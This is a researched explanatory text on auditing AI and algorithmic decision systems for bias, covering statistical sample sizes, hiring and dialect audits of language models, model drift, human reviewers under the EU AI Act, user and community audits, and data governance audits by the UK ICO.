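Suppose a system says yes to about half of all applicants, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points (statisticians call this 80% power). If the auditor sends separate, unrelated applications for each group, the number needed per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 is the usual cut-off for significance and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. With rates of 51% and 49%, *n* is about 9,800, or 19,600 queries in total. Halving the gap to one point would quadruple the number of queries.

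Pairing reduces this a great deal. When both versions of an application get the same answer, they contribute nothing to the gap, so the only noise comes from the pairs with different answers. If *q* is the share of such pairs, the auditor needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *q* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² pairs

For unrelated applications at a 50% selection rate, *q* would be about one half, which gives 9,800 pairs again. But the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,140 pairs would be enough. The model with the highest rate, 15.2%, would require about 3,000.

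GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for only the White candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Resending the same text to a model with no randomness produces the same answer and no new information. If an auditor uses only a few names, thousands of queries may mostly measure the quirks of those names. Gao and colleagues had four pairs from each job posting, so they computed their interval by resampling whole postings.

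An auditor can reduce the number of queries further by using earlier answers to choose each new query. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, do this with real texts whose group labels are known. They train two small stand-in models that both fit the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. They then query the audited system with the texts on which the stand-ins' outputs differ most, and repeat the process until the two gaps are close.

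In one test, the researchers corrupted a hate-speech classifier so that its AUROC differed between groups by about 0.14. Their method estimated this difference to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. On GPT-4.1-mini, which inferred people's occupations from short biographies, it needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748. The large saving on GPT-4.1-mini is less useful than it sounds because the true difference was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the difference itself. The method also needs considerable computing power, and its intervals are less reliable when the stand-ins differ greatly from the audited model.

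Auditors would also like to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. With an ordinary significance test, checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces far too many false alarms. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) proposes tests that allow continuous checking by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the system treats the groups alike. If the claim is true, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so an auditor who gets that far can stop and report a gap. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives similar protection against false alarms to auditors who decide during the audit which groups to compare.

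Early stopping helps most when the gap is large. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested whether a system's gap exceeded a permitted tolerance. When the true gap was near the tolerance, the audit often ran out of queries before reaching a finding. Seeing inside the model does little to make up for a shortage of queries. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.02 when data were scarce, because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs.

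### Names in hiring tests

In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington had three language models rank résumés. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black male-associated names over white male-associated ones. These figures show how often the models favoured one group over another, not by how much, and they don't describe current models well.

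Gao and colleagues found a gap in favour of White names only in GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model in their study from 2023. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names. Some of the results:

| Model | Released | Yes rate for White names minus yes rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
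| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' training after 2023 overcorrected the old bias. That explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it.

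Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less difference between groups in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests, most of them about invented applications for jobs, credit or emergency care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the acceptance rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the interval included zero.

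Vohra and Ravikiran report the limits of their audit more precisely than most auditors do. To check that it could have found a gap, they planted gaps of known size in some of the rankings. They reliably recovered gaps of 0.50 and 0.25, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. The largest ranking penalty in the earlier study they were checking was only 0.067 places. After collecting more data, they could rule out a penalty of that size against Black names in hiring, but not in lending or emergency care.

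Keita and colleagues, on the other hand, found a consistent advantage for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for the male versions. Differences by race varied more from model to model.

A model could favour women in salary estimates and men in interview decisions, or the reverse. These studies also used different models and prompts. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even with instructions against bias. Older studies also conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which Black women received the worst advice and another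 in which hiring recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. An employer therefore needs to test its own model, task and prompt rather than rely on a general finding about language models.

### Dialect and the quality of service

Chatbot users always write in some dialect, even if they never give a name. Early dialect audits compared tweets in African American English with versions that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard American English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) shows that these pairs were not properly matched. The crowdworkers had also corrected punctuation and made the language more formal, and in over 10% of cases the original contained more swear words than the rewritten version. A model might respond worse to the original because of the swearing rather than the dialect.

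Harvey and colleagues instead took questions that Amazon suggests for Rufus, its shopping chatbot, and converted them into five other dialects of English with a rule-based tool. They also removed punctuation and added typos, then entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand in the Amazon app. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English.

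Much of the problem came from product questions that left out the verb "is", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus failed on 25 of 36 such questions (69%), usually by searching for other products. When the question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", it answered incorrectly in only 6 of 108 cases (6%). An audit can detect an effect this large without thousands of queries. But the prompts were variations on a much smaller set of questions, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be if every prompt were independent.

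The result is also unusually useful because it shows what Amazon should fix. But the test used text that a tool had converted into a dialect, so the result is evidence about that text rather than about the dialect's speakers, who may write to a chatbot differently. Harvey and colleagues think it is better to collect prompts from real speakers, but outside auditors often can't afford to.

### When the audited model changes

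A company that rents a language model from a provider doesn't control when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how this affects an audit by repeating one over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in total. In each call, a model read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The profiles varied the founder's gender, origin and university. Each combination of model and pitch received 5,400 calls per round.

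The largest consistent effect was a premium for founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over those from less prestigious universities in the same countries. Facchini uses this premium as a bias large enough to follow over time, but doesn't claim that it is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and might be relevant to an investor. The table gives the premium as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

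| Model in September 2025 | Premium | What happened to it | Successor's premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.47 | Still available under the same name, with a premium of 0.37 | 0.34 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.42 | Retired on 1 June 2026 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the access route used for the audit | 0.77 |
| mistral-large-2411 | 0.23 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 0.51 |

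After a year, only one of the four models was still available to audit in the same way, and its premium was about four-fifths of its earlier size. The prompts were identical. Five weeks later, the premium was 0.38, which suggests random variation between runs was small.

The evidence is stronger that the model's behaviour changed than that this premium shrank. The drop in the premium is statistically significant if each call counts as a separate observation, but not if each of the 36 founder names does, which is the safer way to count. A joint test of nine effects, including gender and origin, was significant even by the safer method (*p* = 0.005). For example, French names had an advantage of 0.30 over White American names in 2025 and none in 2026. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it ran it, and the 2025 records don't show which version answered.

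The direction of the premium was much more stable. It was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found a significant premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. But its form could change. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage meanwhile fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement. (Three of the four successors were tested a year after the originals, so time and the change of model are hard to separate.)

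Providers don't promise enough warning for yearly audits to work. Facchini found notice periods of zero to six months for widely available models, and no contract that guaranteed a model would stay the same. Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice for a model, though their policies stated six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and announced this in a changelog. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids the problem.

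Facchini proposes that providers identify the exact model version in every response and that a change of model trigger a new audit. Both would help. Another proposal, to audit a whole class of models instead of one, works only for biases that persist across the class. The premium for elite universities persisted, but the racial gap in Gao and colleagues' tests changed direction between model generations.

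### What a matched test can miss

Made-up cases may not resemble real ones, and a model may respond differently if the test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names and asked for a ranking. The models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked what the request was for, described 89% of such requests as tests of fairness or bias. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. However, a test that always ends in a tie can't detect a racial preference if there is one.

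Auditors can respond by disguising the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four candidates different qualifications and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with strong and weak applications. The models then described only 2% of requests as fairness tests. The rotation has to be exact. In one of their follow-up tests, Black names appeared more often on weaker applications, which created a false gap of 0.32 rating points that disappeared when they corrected the mistake. Being listed first also raised a candidate's ranking by about as much as the largest demographic effect.

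Disguise helps less against an operator who recognises the auditor and alters the system's answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that still works if the operator falsifies some comparisons, but only if the chance of falsifying any one of them stays below one half, a limit that a determined operator could exceed.

Another objection is that a name may suggest income, education or citizenship as well as race or gender, and "Mrs." shows that a woman is married. Keita and colleagues' résumés also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.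 Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

Auditors can identify the cause more clearly by using many names and varying one marker at a time. The objection also matters less for some purposes. If a system rejects applicants because their names suggest they are poor, they miss out on the job however the auditor classifies the bias.

A bigger problem is that a matched test holds everything else constant, including the factors through which discrimination often works. Swapping names would have revealed nothing about the pymetrics models, for example, because they didn't take names as input. A matched test can show that a marker changes a decision, but finding no change doesn't rule out unequal outcomes. An auditor needs real decision records to look for those.

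Finally, many audits test a language model by itself, but the product people use adds instructions, filters and other data. Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions that may or may not have come from Amazon. The copy matched the real chatbot more than 90% of the time on whether an answer expressed uncertainty. But it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to check whether answers were correct, and it could not have revealed the failure with the missing verb. Testing the real product is slower but clearly better when auditors have the resources.

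Even the finished product may only advise a recruiter, so testing the software doesn't show what the recruiter decides. The original experiments with fictitious applicants included the recruiter's decision, because they measured whether the employer called back.

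## Human reviewers, users and affected communities as auditors

Most employers that use hiring software leave the final decision to a person. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Employers and lawmakers often treat the reviewer as a safeguard against the software's mistakes.

A reviewer approves or overrides one output at a time and can stop a harm before it happens. Users and affected people can look for harms that no expert thought to test for, but they usually have no power over individual decisions and depend on others to act on what they find.

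### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

The detection rate and false alarm rate apply to a reviewer as well as to an audit. Suppose a decision has two options and the system gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer overrides a share *d* of the wrong outputs and a share *a* of the right ones. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*a*

If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors but also overrides 5% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%, slightly worse than with no reviewer. Because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones, this reviewer would have to catch more than 45% of the errors to lower the error rate.

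A reviewer usually needs information the system lacks to make better decisions than it does. A social worker who knows what a caller has just reported may have such information. A recruiter who reads the same résumé as the software can only weigh the same facts differently. The reviewer also needs enough time to use the information, the authority to override the system without being punished, and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out.

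Even a well-equipped reviewer can miss unfair treatment of a group, because it may be visible only across many cases. A recruiter who sees a dozen applications without calculating anything is unlikely to notice it. To detect it, someone has to record the recommendations and the final decisions and compare them by group.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that covers uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

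The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

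The article covers a reviewer's authority and understanding of the system, but not how much time a reviewer should have or whether they should learn how their decisions turned out. The duty to monitor for anomalies could include looking for patterns across groups, though this isn't explicit in the text.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also note that the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias arises within the deployer's organisation, partly from reviewers' motivation and the way the organisation works. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. The awareness duty is also hard to enforce, because showing that a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been. More fundamentally, being aware of a bias doesn't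 necessarily prevent it.

### An experiment with biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI system gives them racially biased advice. They recruited participants in the United States through an online research platform and kept usable data from 528 of them, covering 1,526 hiring decisions. The jobs came from 16 occupations, half well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

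For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. Earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

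Participants made their first decision without AI. For the next three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, and also tested the same bias in the opposite direction. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

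The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates, and the estimated probability that participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
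| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference without AI or with neutral AI. When the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its preferences almost exactly. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and either no advice or neutral advice were statistically significant, and the other three involved moderate bias.

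The design probably exaggerates how much people defer to AI in real hiring. Because the candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and a small nudge was enough to change which group had the majority. Most participants also weren't experienced recruiters and had nothing at stake. But real recruiters also often face close choices between qualified people, and in those cases a biased tool can do harm without recommending anyone obviously unsuitable.

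#### What the researchers tried as a remedy

Some participants took an implicit association test before the hiring task, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. People who took it before the task were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resistant to biased AI.

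The evidence for that is weak. The test's overall effect on stereotyped choices was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also covered decisions made without AI, so it doesn't show that participants became less willing to follow the AI's advice. Their scores on the test did not predict their decisions either.

Scepticism about the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. When severe bias matched common stereotypes, participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average, compared with 49.3% when the bias went against stereotypes. People may notice familiar kinds of bias more easily than unfamiliar ones. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is a good reason not to accept a reviewer's assurance that they ignore the software.

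### Evidence from real decisions

Professional recruiters did better in a study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 job openings that the portal's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each opening, an algorithm recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list. The site hid candidates' names, photos, gender and dates of birth.

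The table gives the impact ratio for women. For each job, the researchers compared the people the recruiter had contacted with an equal number of the algorithm's top recommendations.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| … of whom found on the list | 0.79 |
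| … of whom found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

For the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the algorithm's own ratio was 0.71, so human involvement cut the gap from 29% to about 15%. Part of the improvement came from choosing among the recommendations and part from searching for people who weren't on the list. Among recruiters who worked without the list, the ratio rose from 0.69 for the CVs they saw to 0.81 for the people they contacted, which suggests closer attention helped.

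Recruiters still left a considerable gap between men and women. When Kaya and Bogers compared CVs within each of 87 job categories, men had the advantage in 85% of them, so a shortage of women in some trades can't fully explain the gap. The ratios don't account for individual qualifications, however, so they can't be used to tell how much of the gap was unfair.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. The comparison between 0.85 and 0.81 is weak support for this, because recruiters decided when to use the list, partly by the difficulty of the job and the industry. The comparison between the algorithm and the recruiters on the same jobs is more convincing. (Kaya works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.)

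#### Admissions officers and the score they saw

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on real admissions decisions at a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had trained two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and they chose at random which model's score to display.

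If officers had followed the score closely, applicants would have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study could rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point.

Even one percentage point would matter here, because only about 4% of these applicants got in and an extra point would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter. The two scores also differed by only about two steps on average, a much weaker influence than the severe bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

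The result also doesn't show that officers caught the models' mistakes. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have given the score little weight, or relied on it but ignored small differences. A reviewer who ignores a system avoids its errors but also misses the benefit of its correct advice.

#### Child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides stronger evidence that experts can use an algorithm without obeying it. It reports a randomised trial of child protection decisions in one US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be placed in foster care within two years.

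Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although those teams investigated no more families overall and didn't simply pick the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, because the tool summarised a family's history, they were free to discuss what had changed and what the caller was now alleging.

The trial compared people who had the algorithm with people who didn't. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate is based on statistical modelling rather than on the random assignment.

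Other studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9% when call screeners used a similar tool, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. Another study of child welfare screening found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In Kentucky, however, judges departed from a recommended default on bail more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened racial disparities.

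### When human review works

The reviewers who improved on an algorithm generally had information or options beyond its output. The child protection teams knew what the caller had alleged, and Jobindex's recruiters could search for people the algorithm had not recommended. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues' participants had only five short résumés and a recommendation.

The form of the advice may also matter, because a reviewer given a score as one input among many still has to make a judgement, whereas a reviewer given a recommended candidate can simply accept it. Group discussion may help too, since workers have to explain their decisions to colleagues. None of these studies varied such features one at a time, so they can't show which made the difference.

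Even reviewers with experience and authority can make outcomes less equal, as Kentucky's judges did with their overrides. Oversight replaces some of the system's errors with the reviewer's own, so it reduces bias only if the reviewer is less biased than the system in the cases they change. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, were biased in the opposite direction to the city's first fraud model.

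A more accurate system can also make its reviewers less careful, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers cite his experiment, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs to test the reviewers as well as the software. The fact that reviewers can override the system is poor evidence that they will. The organisation can compare the system's recommendations with the final decisions, as Kaya and Bogers did, and check whether overrides help or hurt each group. It could also give reviewers a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many they catch.

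### Harms that experts don't think to test

Expert auditors can miss harms they don't think to look for. The Eticas Foundation, which audits AI systems with the communities they affect, argues that auditors often test their own hypotheses rather than those suggested by the experience of the people a system affects. For example, people with disabilities who reviewed AI-generated images for researchers pointed out that the images mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, looking sad, lonely and inactive. Counting how often disabled people appear would not have revealed this.

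Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, a website that helps ordinary users audit image generators. Their study shows how such an audit works, from recruiting people to verifying their reports.

The auditors were 45 students at a US university, from fields including engineering, design and public policy. Deng and colleagues chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool.

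After a short introduction, the students spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They could view the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality. About 74% of all reports involved this kind of comparison.

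On a reporting form, students described what they had seen, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. They could also state that a report concerned their own identity. They submitted 164 reports.

The students tagged each report by type of harm and affected group, and the website showed which topics others had neglected. Even so, race and gender, which experts already test heavily, made up 69% of the tags for affected groups.

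The researchers recruited 84 other people online and paid them to verify the reports. On average, 80% of them said they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful.

That 80% doesn't measure how many reports were correct. A verifier can understand a complaint without knowing whether the problem appears regularly or only in one batch of images. A report can also be right even when most verifiers reject it. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most verifiers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people whose groups had few members among the verifiers. Deciding by majority vote could therefore discard the findings that make user audits worthwhile.

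Ten people who evaluate AI products for a living reviewed the results and found the reports useful. But the study didn't track whether any report led to a fix. It also didn't compare the students with experts testing the same model, so it provides little evidence of what share of the harms the students found.

#### A test with a planted fault

A workshop study in Glasgow comes closer to measuring what users miss. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) invited 21 people to audit a search engine for Wikipedia articles. Participants compared a simple keyword-matching program with a neural network that takes account of meaning. They wrote their concerns on sticky notes and discussed as a group what harm the rankings might do.

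For the search "famous doctor", the neural network scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether relevant results appear near the top, while the keyword program scored 0.09. Participants noticed that the network's results were mostly about European men, which the relevance score does not measure.

This is a fair criticism of relevance scores, but it is weaker evidence that users find what experts miss. An expert who counted the results by gender and region would have found the same imbalance. The organisers had also just shown participants a search for "chemist" whose results lacked diversity, so the participants knew what to look for.

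In the last task, the researchers planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. The participants saw only five results and knew they were there to audit the system. Yet they accepted the ranking as genuine, and became suspicious only after the organisers had repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

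Rezk and colleagues blame the trust that participants had developed in the neural network because it did well in earlier tasks. If they are right, users who audit a system are prone to defer to it, as reviewers did in hiring experiments. A study with one planted fault and 21 people can't establish a general detection rate, but it does show that users reporting no problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

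#### Communities that choose the question

In a community-led audit, affected people help decide what to investigate. The Eticas Foundation's *Latest News* page announces a 2026 guide to such audits that covers seven use cases in four countries over nearly a decade. The foundation's *Community-Led AI Audits* lists a published audit of RisCanvi, a tool that assesses how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The foundation describes this audit as the first adversarial audit of an AI system used in criminal justice in Europe. Outsiders carry out adversarial audits without relying on the operator's cooperation.

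Tools like this are hard for users to audit the way the students did, because a prisoner can't enter a hundred invented cases and compare the scores. Prisoners and their lawyers can describe how officials use a score and whether anyone explains it or lets them challenge it, but detecting a pattern still requires records from many cases.

Affected people can also question whether a system should exist, which a test of its outputs can't settle. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients and advocates did so when it opposed the city's fraud model.

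#### Who takes part, and who does the work

Neither the 45 students nor the 21 people in Glasgow, most of them under 35 and recruited through a university, can represent everyone a system affects. This matters less for discovering harms than for measuring them, because one person's report is enough to reveal a problem, but the number of reports about a group depends heavily on who took part and what examples they saw. In Deng and colleagues' study, students who viewed more examples reported more harms per prompt, but many of their reports were close variations on those examples.

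The work also takes time, and the people with the most relevant experience may be asked to do it repeatedly. Rezk and colleagues paid £40 for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop. WeAudit's students could keep discussing their findings for three weeks in their spare time, but only 17 of the 45 posted a comment. The Eticas Foundation objects that crowdsourced audits, including companies' prize contests for finding faults, largely shift the burden of auditing onto the public. Payment would answer part of that objection, but a company that pays can also steer people away from awkward questions.

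Software could take over some of the labour. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of WeAudit's designers, proposes AI agents that suggest prompts, point out possible failures, draft reports and combine the findings. This could save users a lot of time, but it could also bring back the original problem if people start to report what the agents suggest instead of what they notice themselves.

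User audits are most useful when experts follow them up. The student who noticed the poor images of Pakistani people had a hypothesis based on a handful of pictures, and would probably never have tested it on a larger sample. An expert might never have thought to check this, but could do so by generating several hundred images for each nationality, having people rate their quality without seeing the prompts, and estimating the difference.

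## Data governance audits

A data governance audit looks for ways a company mishandles people's data, such as copying their online profiles without telling them or keeping their records forever. A company can do this before its AI system makes any decision.

The auditor can examine the organisation's records about a dataset, such as contracts and deletion logs, or the dataset itself. The records can show why the organisation collected the data and who received it, which is rarely clear from the data alone. To check whether the records are accurate, the auditor has to examine the dataset.

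### Following a dataset through its records

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The companies took part voluntarily, according to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Their tools searched for candidates, scored applications, or assessed people through games and interviews. The ICO excluded generative AI and biometric uses such as emotion detection from the audits. Its auditors read policies and technical documents and interviewed privacy and technical staff.

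Some of these companies kept large databases of potential candidates, which they had copied from job sites and social media or bought from data vendors. An auditor could follow such a database through eight steps:

| Step | What the auditor examines | Example of a failure | What paper can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List of datasets, fields and data flows | The list omits a field | That no unlisted dataset exists |
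| Origin | Vendor contracts, collection logs | Nobody knows where a vendor got its data | That the vendor's account is true |
| Legal basis | Stated purposes, legal assessments | A new use conflicts with the original purpose | That actual use matches the stated purpose |
| Documentation | Dataset descriptions, risk assessments | Documents are undated or unfinished | That the description fits the contents |
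| Quality and representativeness | Error checks, counts by group | Some groups are nearly absent | That the labels are correct |
| Access controls | Permission lists, access logs | Former staff can still log in | That nobody made an unlogged copy |
| Onward sharing | Contracts, transfer logs | A recipient has no limits on reuse | What recipients did with their copies |
| Retention and deletion | Retention schedule, deletion logs | Records outlast the stated limit | That every copy and backup is gone |

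An inventory should include data that the company creates as well as data it collects. Several providers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and added the guesses to their profiles. UK law treats such guesses as sensitive data, but the providers didn't always treat them that way or clearly tell candidates about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that traditional data governance covers only collected information, whereas AI systems also infer, generate and remember information.

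To check where data came from, an auditor needs lineage records, which identify the source and list every later change. One provider had bought profiles in bulk without checking where the vendor got them. Even complete lineage records can be wrong if the vendor lied about its sources, so the auditor may need to trace a sample of profiles back to the original websites.

The legal basis depends on what a company does with the data. Most providers had reused candidates' data to train, test or maintain their tools, and many couldn't show that this was compatible with their original purpose for collecting it. Some also called themselves "processors", meaning firms that only follow a client's instructions, and tried to leave all legal responsibility with the recruiters. But a contract alone can't determine a provider's legal role. A provider that uses several clients' data to build its own product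 is a "controller", with its own legal duties.

An audit may find documentation that is nearly worthless. One provider had not reviewed its data protection impact assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. It had left some questions unfinished and described risks to itself instead of to candidates. Other providers had completed their assessments just before the audit, which is poor evidence that they considered the risks when they designed their systems.

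A data quality check should cover how the company split its data into training and test sets. One provider had tried to split its whole database this way, but it wasn't clear how the provider kept the two sets separate. If the same records end up in both, the tool can look more accurate than it is.

The clearest gap between paper and practice concerned retention. A provider's privacy notice stated that it kept profiles for one year. In practice, the year restarted whenever the company updated a profile, so it kept most of the database indefinitely. An auditor who read only the notice would have found nothing wrong. A better check is to plant a test record, ask the company to delete it, and then search the live system and the backups. (Even a complete deletion leaves open whether a model already trained on the record can leak it, which is a question for a privacy audit.)

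### How companies responded to the ICO

The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. It also found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and tools that collected far more personal information than they needed. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part.

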